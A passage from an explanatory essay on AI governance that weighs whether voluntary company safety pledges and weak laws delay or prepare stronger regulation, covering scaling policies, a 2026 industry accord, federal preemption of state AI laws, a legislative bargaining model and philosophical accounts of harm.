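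A high score is just as hard to interpret. A company earned a point for any practice it documented, even if it would have adopted the practice without the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that signers of future commitments publish a report after six months, partly to show what they have changed. Without such reports, the study can't provide a value for V in the earlier arithmetic, the damage that the measure itself prevented.

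In Glachant's model of voluntary agreements, a polluter keeps its promise because it expects a law if it doesn't. The White House set up no mechanism to monitor whether the AI companies kept their promises, so for the first year and a half, nobody in Congress could have known which companies deserved the threat of a law. The study that scored the companies appeared in 2025, after the administration that had secured the commitments had left office.

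### The argument over scaling policies

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, Anthropic described capabilities that would make a model too dangerous to keep developing without better safeguards, and pledged to pause if it couldn't implement them. Within weeks, people who broadly agreed about the dangers of AI were arguing over whether such policies would lead to regulation or replace it.

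Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the idea, thought that companies adopting these policies made effective regulation more likely, and said he would have had significant reservations if he had believed the opposite. His support therefore depended partly on a political prediction, as did Holden Karnofsky's. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that a general call to pause AI doesn't specify what would end the pause, while a scaling policy sets conditions for both stopping and resuming. Governments could then make those conditions compulsory.

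Simeon Campos, who founded the nonprofit SaferAI, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that responsible scaling policies left out basic parts of risk management as other industries practise it, such as a stated level of risk that the company would accept. He thought the format let companies oversell what they were doing and would do harm on balance unless they changed it. A legislator who took the name "responsible scaling" at face value might conclude that the companies had the risk under control.

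At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and keep their models within them. If they couldn't, they agreed to potentially halt development or deployment. Before the next summit, in February 2025, they were to publish frameworks explaining how they would meet these commitments. METR later counted 12 companies that had published one.

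The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, responded in its *AI Safety Newsletter #36* that campaigners had now got most of what they could from this approach. It called the policies useful as one layer of defence, but argued that companies could break them without serious consequences and that the pursuit of profit would weaken them. It did not claim that the policies had forestalled a law, but it wanted the movement to put its political energy into binding requirements, including rules for the chips and data centres that AI development depends on. A partial measure can also forestall a stronger rule in this way, even if legislators ignore it, because the people who would have campaigned for a law may have spent a year campaigning for the measure.

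One reader of the newsletter, who described long experience with voluntary commitments in other industries, thought this understated their value. A company that abandons a public promise looks untrustworthy to its employees and to regulators, and it may face legal claims if it used the promise in advertising or in statements to shareholders. Large organisations build teams and procedures around a commitment, which makes it hard to drop, and in many industries voluntary practices were the first step towards legal requirements. The reader also worried that if campaigners dismiss each step as soon as a company takes it, companies have less reason to take the next.

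### What has happened to the frameworks since?

Events in Europe mostly support the defenders of voluntary commitments. In November 2023, late in negotiations on the European Union's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. This open attempt to substitute self-regulation for a binding rule failed. The final Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies that don't comply can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

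The EU then explained what those duties meant in practice in a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers that sign it agree to write a safety and security framework, define levels of risk in advance and state what they will do at each level. Much of this closely resembles what companies had already promised at Seoul. Signing the Code is optional, but the duties behind it are binding, and a company that refuses to sign has to show by other means that it complies. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

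The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any of the company frameworks existed, so the frameworks did not cause the EU to legislate. They made the law easier to apply, but they may also have made it milder, as in Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell's model, because officials who start from what companies already do may not require much more. Whether that happened here is hard to tell without knowing what the Code's drafters would have written without the frameworks.

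Britain planned to turn the Seoul commitments into law. The Labour government elected in July 2024 had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and that November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would make the existing voluntary agreements legally binding. The government had not introduced the bill by the end of 2025. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were holding back to stay aligned with the Trump administration. If so, the voluntary commitments served as the basis for the bill and were not the reason for its delay.

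In the United States, the frameworks have served as a template for state laws such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish one. Semafor reported in June 2026 that a draft federal bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan was likely to reflect standards from California, Illinois and New York, and that OpenAI was urging Congress to build on state measures. So a company practice from 2023 had reached a federal bill by 2026, roughly by the route Hubinger described.

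OpenAI, Google and Meta signed the voluntary Seoul commitments in 2024. Months later they opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required large developers to write and follow safety protocols, and the governor vetoed it. Signing the commitments did not guarantee that a company would support a legal version, though a company may have good reasons to support a practice and oppose a particular law requiring it.

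The critics' best evidence is Anthropic's own policy. In February 2026 the company replaced it with a version built around safety roadmaps and published risk reports. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The Center for AI Safety had warned of this kind of erosion in 2024. Hubinger's argument depended on the pledge to pause, which Anthropic dropped before any American law had adopted it.

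A law that only required companies to publish frameworks would not have stopped Anthropic from weakening its pause commitment, because it could have published the weaker version and complied. Defenders of voluntary commitments can reply that, like METR, they never thought such commitments would be enough, and that when a company gives up a pledge because its rivals are not bound by it, this shows why the pledge needed to become law. That reply is reasonable, but it implies that the policies had to lead to regulation before competition weakened them, which did not happen with the pause commitment.

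In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Tony Rost compares six ways of governing AI. He rates voluntary laboratory commitments the weakest in design, but calls them the mechanism that actually operates for the most capable systems. Rost acknowledges that these ratings are one analyst's. Still, three years after companies made voluntary commitments meant to last until regulation arrived, his description fits the United States well at the federal level.

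### The accord of September 2026

The September accord asks each of its six signers for four layers of control. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* sets them out:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into other systems.
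2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The third layer is the most substantial, because companies still do much of their own safety testing. The second and fourth could also matter inside a company whose engineers and executives disagree. But the text lets each company choose its auditor. Companies also face no penalty for falling short and do not have to publish the audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

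The accord's wording is also weak. Its signers wrote that they "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* objects that a government lawyer would immediately strike out both words, since nobody can show that a company has broken a belief about what it should do. Its writer used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the US committee that reviews foreign investment, and the law required those agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord uses "will" only where the companies agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

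This criticism is slightly too strong, because the signers did commit themselves to something. Another sentence in the accord, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), describes the controls and audits as critical "regardless of whether this is required" and adds that the companies "are committed to doing this". The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers, might conceivably hold a signer to that commitment if the company advertised controls it didn't have. But a violation would be hard to prove without a definition of a robust control or a published audit.

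Compared with the commitments of 2023, the accord is narrower and expects less of the law.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | 16 companies, over a year | 6 companies, on one day |
| Content | Eight commitments, from model testing to research on social risks | Four layers of control and audit |
| Outside checks | External attempts to find flaws in models | An auditor or evaluator that the company picks |
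| Public reporting | Capabilities, limitations and safety tests | No duty to publish audit results |
| Penalties | None | None |
| Future law | Companies keep to the commitments until regulation arrives | Codifying the steps "may make sense" over time |

The last row is the most relevant to whether voluntary commitments forestall regulation. In 2023 the companies wrote as if regulation was coming. In 2026 the signers, who now included the president, treated it as a possibility. "These steps" in the codification line also refers to the four layers, so a law that codified the steps would require audits, but not necessarily the government board in Senator Warner's bill.

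### The bill blocked on the same day

The accord probably did not cause the defeat of Warner's bill. Senator Cruz objected to the bill a few hours before the White House released the accord. According to Roll Call, he opposed the powers of the safety board, wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily or in a closed manner. None of those reasons concerns the accord. Cruz may have known that it was coming, but he had opposed this kind of bill since before the accord existed.

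Senator Kennedy's kill-switch bill had met the same fate on 16 September, without any accord. That day, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, described the window for Congress to act before the midterm elections as "essentially shut". Trump had suggested on 14 September that he wouldn't sign a bill setting new rules for AI. Reuters considered the Senate's bipartisan draft unlikely to become law even if Congress passed it.

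The chance of a federal law in 2026 was already close to zero when the companies signed the accord. The accord could therefore delay a law only if senators who might have voted for one in 2027 decided to wait and see whether the accord worked.

### The case for the accord and the case against

The administration had been making its argument for two weeks. When several AI executives called in September for slower development and a larger role for government, David Sacks answered that they should regulate themselves. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* quotes his post: "Stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." He had a point, since no law stops a company from hiring an auditor, and a chief executive who wants the whole industry to be careful can start with his own firm. But a company that slows down alone may only lose ground to its rivals. That problem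 led Anthropic to weaken its pause, and a law could solve it by binding every company.

On the day of the signing, Vice President JD Vance also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord a positive step in many ways towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (Londoño, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). A flexible standard has an advantage because a detailed rule about testing could be out of date within a year.

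The accord's supporters can draw a stronger argument than any of these from the earlier arithmetic. If a stronger rule had almost no chance of being adopted, even a very small improvement in safety was a gain. This is a fair defence of the companies, because they couldn't make Trump sign a bill, but a poor defence of the administration, whose own opposition was a large part of why the chance was so low.

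Critics have focused on who sets the terms. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked on the Senate floor whether companies heading for the largest stock market flotations in history would really put safety ahead of their share price. Asked a similar question, Trump said the executives are "outstanding people". Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

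These critics mainly argue that the accord does too little, not that it reassures people whose support a stronger rule would need. Mark Zuckerberg did write that the controls and audits "should give people more confidence" in the technology, but he also described the accord to reporters as a start.

Companies have continued to sign pledges elsewhere. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, joined Canada and five other countries in the Paris call for AI safety and security. They agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China have not signed, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the call. Still, six governments have endorsed specific demands that a later treaty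 or national law could reuse.

Some binding pressure has also come from regulators whom the companies' pledges did not satisfy. PYMNTS reports that bank supervisors began acting on the cyber risks of frontier AI months before the accord. The European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. Such rules apply to banks rather than AI developers, so they are no substitute for Warner's bill, but they show that a regulator can use its existing powers to address a narrow problem without waiting for a legislature.

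### Federal bills by December 2026

Saxena reports that on 17 September, before the accord, Obernolte said he hoped for a House hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, and that the pieces of his wider package with Trahan could be ready for a floor vote in December. Instead, by December, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's agreement and might advance it without him.

It is unclear whether the accord caused this delay. The Democrats won both chambers in between, which gave Trahan a reason to ask for more and to wait until January. Her new version would also expand incident reporting, and she would probably have asked for less if the accord had satisfied her.

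AP reported on 4 December that the leading ideas in Congress were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reporting and transparency rules. Lawmakers still disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws and whether to create a new Senate committee for AI. Both disputes began before the accord and can be explained without it.

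Other obstacles remain after the election. With 56 seats, Senate Democrats need Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, and the Democrats have that in neither. A law in 2027 therefore depends on a group of Republican senators and probably on the president, the people who can most easily use the accord as an excuse to wait. Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Force to report on the risks and opportunities of AI by the start of February, 120 days after 4 October. Senators who wanted to delay a decision could cite that as well.

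A voluntary accord can also become an argument for a law. It depends on the character of the people who sign it, so it suffers when one of them loses the public's trust.

### Which evidence points to delay?

The most direct evidence of delay would be a legislator who was ready to act but held back because of a voluntary measure. The closest example is Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee. In June 2026, just after Trump signed his order on voluntary review of new models, she told Semafor that before the order "we were willing to talk". If the order ended that willingness, a voluntary scheme did delay negotiations. But it is not clear that the scheme itself put her off. Semafor had asked whether Congress could pass something that year, and her first answer was "It's June". Many Democrats also preferred to wait until after the election, when they might get more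 credit for a law.

Speaker Johnson's remarks outside the White House on 29 September are further evidence. He described no legislation that he wanted to see and instead praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review, as one would expect of a politician using a voluntary measure to forestall a law. But he had argued against rushing AI legislation on 13 September, so the accord gave him a better argument for a position he already held. It would have delayed a law only if that argument persuaded someone else.

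The evidence that voluntary commitments have prepared the way for binding rules is firmer, though most of it comes from outside Congress. The EU's Code and the state laws use the form of the companies' frameworks, which gave drafters working examples. In Congress, Crowell & Moring found in November that members of both parties supported bills to make risk frameworks compulsory for frontier developers. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, had said in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, hoped on the day of the accord that the industry would work out rules it could operate within, perhaps leading to some sort of certification. This evidence shows that voluntary practice has shaped what legislators propose, but not that they will pass it any sooner.

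Anthropic's retreat from its pledge fits both accounts. Someone who thinks the pledges delayed regulation can argue that they calmed people for two and a half years and then weakened when they became inconvenient. Someone who thinks they prepared the way for it can argue that the retreat proved the need for a law, and that the vocabulary of thresholds and safeguards remained in use. Congress's failure to legislate since 2023 also fits both accounts, as well as a third in which the pledges made no difference to Congress. The stalled children's safety bill and the failure of Kennedy's bill before the accord make the third account hard to dismiss.

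If a federal law passes, its contents may reveal more about the accord's effect than the date of its passage. The Senate draft that Reuters described in September would have let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, whereas the accord lets companies choose their own auditors. If senators drop the government auditors in 2027 and cite the accord as the reason, the accord will have helped weaken the law, even if it also made the law easier to pass.

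## How can a weak AI law block a stronger one?

A weak federal law can make a stronger state law unenforceable if Congress sets a ceiling that states may not exceed. A weak law can also keep a stronger one from passing, because legislators who have already secured some protection have less reason to accept a demanding bill. A voluntary pledge such as the September accord can reduce support for a bill in the same way, but it can't override a state law.

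### What a ceiling takes away

Congress can specify which state laws a federal law overrides, and courts sometimes find that a federal law overrides a state law even where Congress didn't say so. Because people across the country use the same AI models, one large state's safety law may also protect people in other states. A federal law that bars states from setting stricter rules can therefore remove protection for people in every state.

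Suppose the strictest state law in force prevents 15 units of damage nationwide, and a proposed federal law would prevent 20. Suppose also that, if Congress does nothing, there is a 40% chance that some state will soon pass a law that prevents 40. Without the federal law, the expected reduction in damage is 25 units. If the federal law set a ceiling, barring states from passing stricter laws, the reduction would be 20 units. People would be 5 units worse off, even though the federal law is stronger than every state law in force when Congress passes it. If it instead set a floor, which states could exceed, the expected reduction would be 28 units.

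The federal floor has that advantage only if state legislators still want to pass stricter laws. If the floor satisfied them and cut the chance of the stricter state law below 25%, even the floor would be worse than no federal law.

### Federal proposals since 2025

In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a large budget bill. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that it would have overridden all state AI laws except generally applicable ones and replaced them with "essentially nothing", so it was hardly a partial safety measure. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed the moratorium. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

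President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that a federal regulatory scheme overrides a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

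The bills of 2026 offered federal duties in exchange for limits on the states.

| Proposal | State rules it would block | Duration | Federal duties in exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Almost all AI-specific laws | 10 years | Essentially none |
| Draft Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" how developers build models | 3 years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside verification |
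| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | No end date | Much the same, plus a power to suspend dangerous models |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Laws less protective than the federal one | Full text not yet released | Much the same, with more reporting and auditing |

The June draft would have displaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), complained that it would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent)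 asked Congress to drop the freeze, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

Charlie Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but that it would still do more harm than good as written. His view is useful because he wanted a federal law. Illinois, for example, requires audits, but developers pay their own auditors and the statute gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed rules. He expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. A federal agency could license auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest. It could also demand more than California's law, which xAI complies with by publishing a framework that describes its practices cursorily.

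Bullock objected mainly to the scope of the override. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could be sure how broadly courts would interpret it. He would have accepted a law that replaced state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports with federal ones.

### What section 9(b) would block

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, came close to making that trade. Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, backed the bill after its sponsors narrowed the override, according to Trahan's office.

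Section 9(b) of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. States would keep their generally applicable laws, rules for people and businesses that use AI, protections for minors and control over what state governments buy. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at statutes such as those in California, New York and Illinois, although the word "new" might suggest that existing state laws would survive.

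ARI objected that the override would start immediately, while the federal system of outside verification would take years to build. The bill's deadlines support this objection. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports, so a state's reporting duty could lapse months before any federal office was ready to receive reports. The largest developers would not need to hire a licensed verifier until a year after the department licensed the first one able to take the work.

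The bill may also override more state law than its own duties replace. Its federal duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but the override clause on incident reporting covers safety or security incidents involving "an AI model", with no compute threshold. Read literally, the clause would stop a state from creating a new reporting duty specifically for smaller developers, even though they would have no federal one. ARI had a similar worry about laws that protect patients and consumers.

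A less noticed clause would limit the federal government's power to restrict AI models. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of up to 90. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground by any other means. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock reports that in practice this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. If the bill had been law, Anthropic might have challenged the order as unenforceable.

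A clear emergency power with a right to a hearing may well be better than improvised use of export controls. But the power depends on one official's willingness to act, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. If the secretary refused to use it, the law would have closed off the alternatives.

Trahan's outline of 19 November turned section 9(b) into a floor, but someone would still have to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal one. A bill that Utah's legislature rejected in 2026 illustrates the difficulty. Broadband Breakfast reports that it gave developers 15 days to report a safety incident, whereas the FRONTIER Act generally allows 72 hours. However, the bill also required child protection plans for popular chatbots and let whistleblowers sue. Had it passed, a court comparing the two laws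 clause by clause might have struck out only the reporting deadline, while a court comparing them as a whole could have upheld or rejected the entire state law.

### One national standard or many

Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argues that the industry wants a consistent national standard and that overriding state law is only a means to it. At a debate on 1 December, which Keith reported, he pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they can use for this. He also worried that states would define AI products differently. Such conflicts cost small companies the most, he said, and might lead some services to leave a state.

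The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) made a different argument for a single standard in the FAQ it released with the June draft. It pointed out that state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules, so the public would not depend on one federal agency. The office cited the Clean Air Act as a model of shared enforcement, but that law also lets states set stricter limits on factories.

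State legislators reply that Congress learns from what they try first. The June draft supports this claim, since Bullock found that some of its transparency rules come almost word for word from California's SB 53. In their letter to Congress, the legislators also predicted that technology companies would use the freeze to attack state laws in court. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave any direct contradictions to the ordinary rules on conflicts between state and federal law.

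Schruers' argument is strongest where state laws contradict each other. It is weaker for frontier safety, where the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois are nearly identical and a developer can usually comply with all three by meeting the strictest requirement on each point. A stronger case for a ceiling on frontier safety rules is that one state might set a bad or very costly rule for the whole country. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican behind the rejected bill, partly agrees with a national approach. He would have the federal government deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines but leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states.

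### How the present law limits the next one

A weak law can also limit later laws through bargaining, as a model of local budgets shows. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) considers an official who proposes a budget, such as one for schools, that voters can only accept or reject. The official wants to spend as much as possible. If voters reject the proposal, spending goes to a fallback level that the official can't change.

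Romer and Rosenthal prove that if the fallback budget is less than the median voter wants, lowering it further never reduces the budget the official can pass, and may increase it. Voters will accept more spending than they want if the alternative is a school with almost no money.

The same reasoning applies to an AI bill if one legislator's vote decides whether it passes. Suppose laws range from 0 (no protection) to 100 (very strict). The deciding legislator's ideal is 50 and the present law is at 10, which is 40 points away. The legislator will accept any bill at least as close to 50 as the present law, so a bill as strict as 90 can pass. If a weak law first moves the present law to 40, only 10 points from the ideal, the strictest bill that can pass is 60.

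In general, if the legislator's ideal is m and the present law is q, which is below m, the strictest bill that can follow is 2m − q. Each point of protection that the weak law adds therefore lowers that limit by one point.

The effect is larger if passing a bill takes effort. The last column of the table assumes that the legislator votes for a bill only if it is at least 15 points closer to the ideal than the present law.

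| Present law | Strictest bill that can pass | Strictest bill if passing one takes effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 75 |
| 20 | 80 | 65 |
| 30 | 70 | 55 |
| 40 | 60 | None |

Someone who wants a law at 90 therefore has a reason to oppose one at 40, and a company that fears a law at 90 has a reason to support the weaker one. The deciding legislator is better off with the weak law in either case, since that legislator liked a law at 90 no more than the old law at 10.

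The model assumes that whoever writes the bill wants the strictest law possible and that nobody can amend it. If any legislator could offer amendments, the bill would end up at 50 whether the present law was at 10 or 40. A committee chair who wants a weak law would never propose 90. In Congress, opponents of strict rules have often controlled which AI bills reach a vote, so a weak law may do less to block a stronger one than the example suggests.

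Romer and Rosenthal also study a single vote with fixed preferences, whereas a legislature can return to AI every year and change its mind. If a weak law works well, the deciding legislator may come to want a stricter one. Each point added to that legislator's ideal raises the limit by two, so in the example an increase from 50 to 65 would bring the limit back to 90. A serious accident could also raise the ideal.

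They suggested testing their model on school districts in Oregon. Each district's fall-back budget depended on a figure related to its 1916 spending, increased by 6% a year, so the fall-backs differed for reasons unrelated to current spending. State AI laws don't allow a similar test, because a state's present law usually reflects the same politics that will decide its next one.

### California and New York

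California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safety protocols, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. In his veto message, he wrote that a law focused only on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

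Newsom used the complacency argument against the stronger bill, SB 1047. It was a weak reason for vetoing the bill, since the veto gave people no protection from small models either. The following year he signed SB 53, which also covers only developers of very large models. It requires safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections, but not outside audits or a way to shut models down. If SB 1047 risked giving people false confidence, so does SB 53, though SB 53 promises less and drew on an expert report Newsom commissioned after the veto.

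SB 1047 failed before SB 53 became law, so SB 53 did not block it, but SB 53 could make a successor to SB 1047 harder to pass. In the bargaining model, a governor with Newsom's views has less reason to sign a bill like SB 1047 once SB 53 is in force.

The veto also shows a limit of Romer and Rosenthal's model, which assumes that voters can't hold out for a better proposal. Newsom rejected a strict bill when California had no frontier safety law, and a year later he got a milder one. A bad status quo gives supporters of a strict bill less leverage if the person they need to persuade can wait for a milder bill.

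New York's RAISE Act became weaker before it took effect. The version legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. New York had no frontier AI law of its own, but SB 53 gave Hochul and the companies an alternative to point to. Legislators who wanted a stronger law had to explain why New York should differ from the state where most of these developers are based.

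A weak law in one state can therefore limit a stronger one in another by becoming the standard to copy. It is unclear how much California's law weakened New York's, because without California's example Hochul might have vetoed the bill or demanded larger cuts. The amended act also goes beyond SB 53 in places. It requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and it gives a state agency some power to write rules.

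### When a weak law replaces a stronger one

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. Legislators postponed its start, and xAI and the US Justice Department sued to block it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. EPIC told Broadband Breakfast that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

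The bargaining model also covers this case. If the deciding legislator's ideal is 30 and the present law is at 60, that legislator would accept any replacement between 0 and 60. A law that goes well beyond what that legislator wants is therefore easy to weaken. The lawsuits may have added pressure. If they did, a legal argument that no judge had accepted helped to weaken a state law. But Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law in 2025, months before Trump created the task force to challenge such laws.

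### Illinois and the case for momentum

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed in 2026, has transparency rules much like those in California's SB 53 but also requires outside audits. Broadband Breakfast reports that Connecticut passed a broad AI law the same year, and that its governor signed it although CCIA had asked him to veto it.

These laws are good evidence that SB 53 did not satisfy demand for regulation nationwide, but they are little evidence against the bargaining model, which predicts how a legislature responds to its own existing law. Illinois had no frontier safety law before 2026, so the model predicts that it would accept a stricter bill than a similar state that already had such a law. A better test is whether California and New York find it harder to add audits than Illinois did. If they add them easily, without an accident or a change in who holds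 power, that will count against the model.

One state's partial measure can also help another state go further, as in Illinois, where legislators could take transparency rules that California had already adopted and concentrate on what to add. This may be the main way weak AI laws lead to stronger ones in the United States, and it works only while states are free to pass different laws. Section 9(b) as introduced would have blocked Illinois' audits and stopped other states from copying them.

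Federal law of the kind Bullock supports could also lead to stronger rules, because a federal agency can tighten its regulations without a new vote in Congress. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and could raise them later. But according to the sponsors' summary, the department could also raise the size thresholds, which would exempt more developers, and the summary mentions no power to lower them.

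Trahan's federal minimum would leave states free to pass stronger laws, but the bill may then win fewer votes, because companies that want a federal law mainly to replace state laws would have less reason to support it.

A ceiling that expires, as in the June draft, is a possible compromise. If Congress did not act within three years, states could regulate developers again. Companies would dislike that, so they might accept a stricter federal law to avoid it. With a permanent ceiling, they could keep the weak law by blocking any new one.

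## Is forestalling a stronger rule a harm to anyone?

In the federal ceiling example, people lost 5 units of protection overall. That total doesn't show whether the law harmed anyone, because "harm" ordinarily refers to something that happens to particular people. A measure can reduce the total damage and still leave some people worse off.

The usual starting point is the counterfactual comparative account, on which an act harms someone if and only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Feinberg's *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming* (1986) uses a version of it to examine lawsuits over children born with severe impairments, and Justin Klocksiem's *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) answers five objections to it. Accounts of this kind are still dominant, according to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual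 accounts of harm* (2026), which announces a new paper attacking them.

### Twenty people and eighty people

Suppose a danger will kill 100 people unless somebody acts. Legislators are about to pass a rule that would save all of them. A company then adopts a partial measure that saves 20, the legislators drop the rule, and the other 80 die.

Without the measure, the stronger rule would have passed and the 80 people who died would be alive, so the measure harms each of them. It doesn't harm the 20, who would have survived either way.

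The company might reply that all 100 would have died if nobody had done anything, so it saved 20 people and took nothing from the rest. But the account compares what happened with what would have happened without the measure, and in this case the rule would have passed.

Some philosophers think context determines which comparison counts. If so, the company and its critics could both be right. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against Alastair Norcross's version of that view.

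Oddly, the account implies that the measure doesn't benefit the 20 people whose lives it saved, because the rule would have saved them too. On this account, the measure harms 80 people and benefits nobody. One response is to make every claim of harm or benefit relative to a stated alternative. The measure then benefits the 20 compared with no protection and harms the 80 compared with the rule. Carlson (2018) tentatively argues that this "contrastive" version doesn't help the account much. It would at least make people say which comparison they mean, which they often don't in arguments about AI pledges.

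### Failing to help

A common objection is that the account counts too many failures to help as harms. In an example that goes back to Ben Bradley, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on the account, Batman's decision harms him. Most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit Robin.

Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Doing Harm*, describe a case closer to a partial measure. Batman has two sets of clubs and gives Robin the slightly worse one, which is still very good. If he hadn't, he would have given Robin the better set. The account implies that this generous present harms Robin. It also implies that if a company was going to protect all 100 people at its own expense but chose a cheaper measure that protects 20, it would harm the other 80. Many people would say only that the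 company did less good than it could have.

Defenders point out that the account doesn't turn every failure to help into a harm. Suppose Clark considers giving Jimmy $50 and decides against it. If he hadn't made that decision, he might have stayed undecided or forgotten about it, and Jimmy still wouldn't have received the $50. Likewise, a committee chair who decides not to schedule a bill harms the 80 only if she would otherwise have scheduled it. Carlson and colleagues find this reply plausible, provided that "Jimmy's not receiving $50" isn't itself an event that could harm him.

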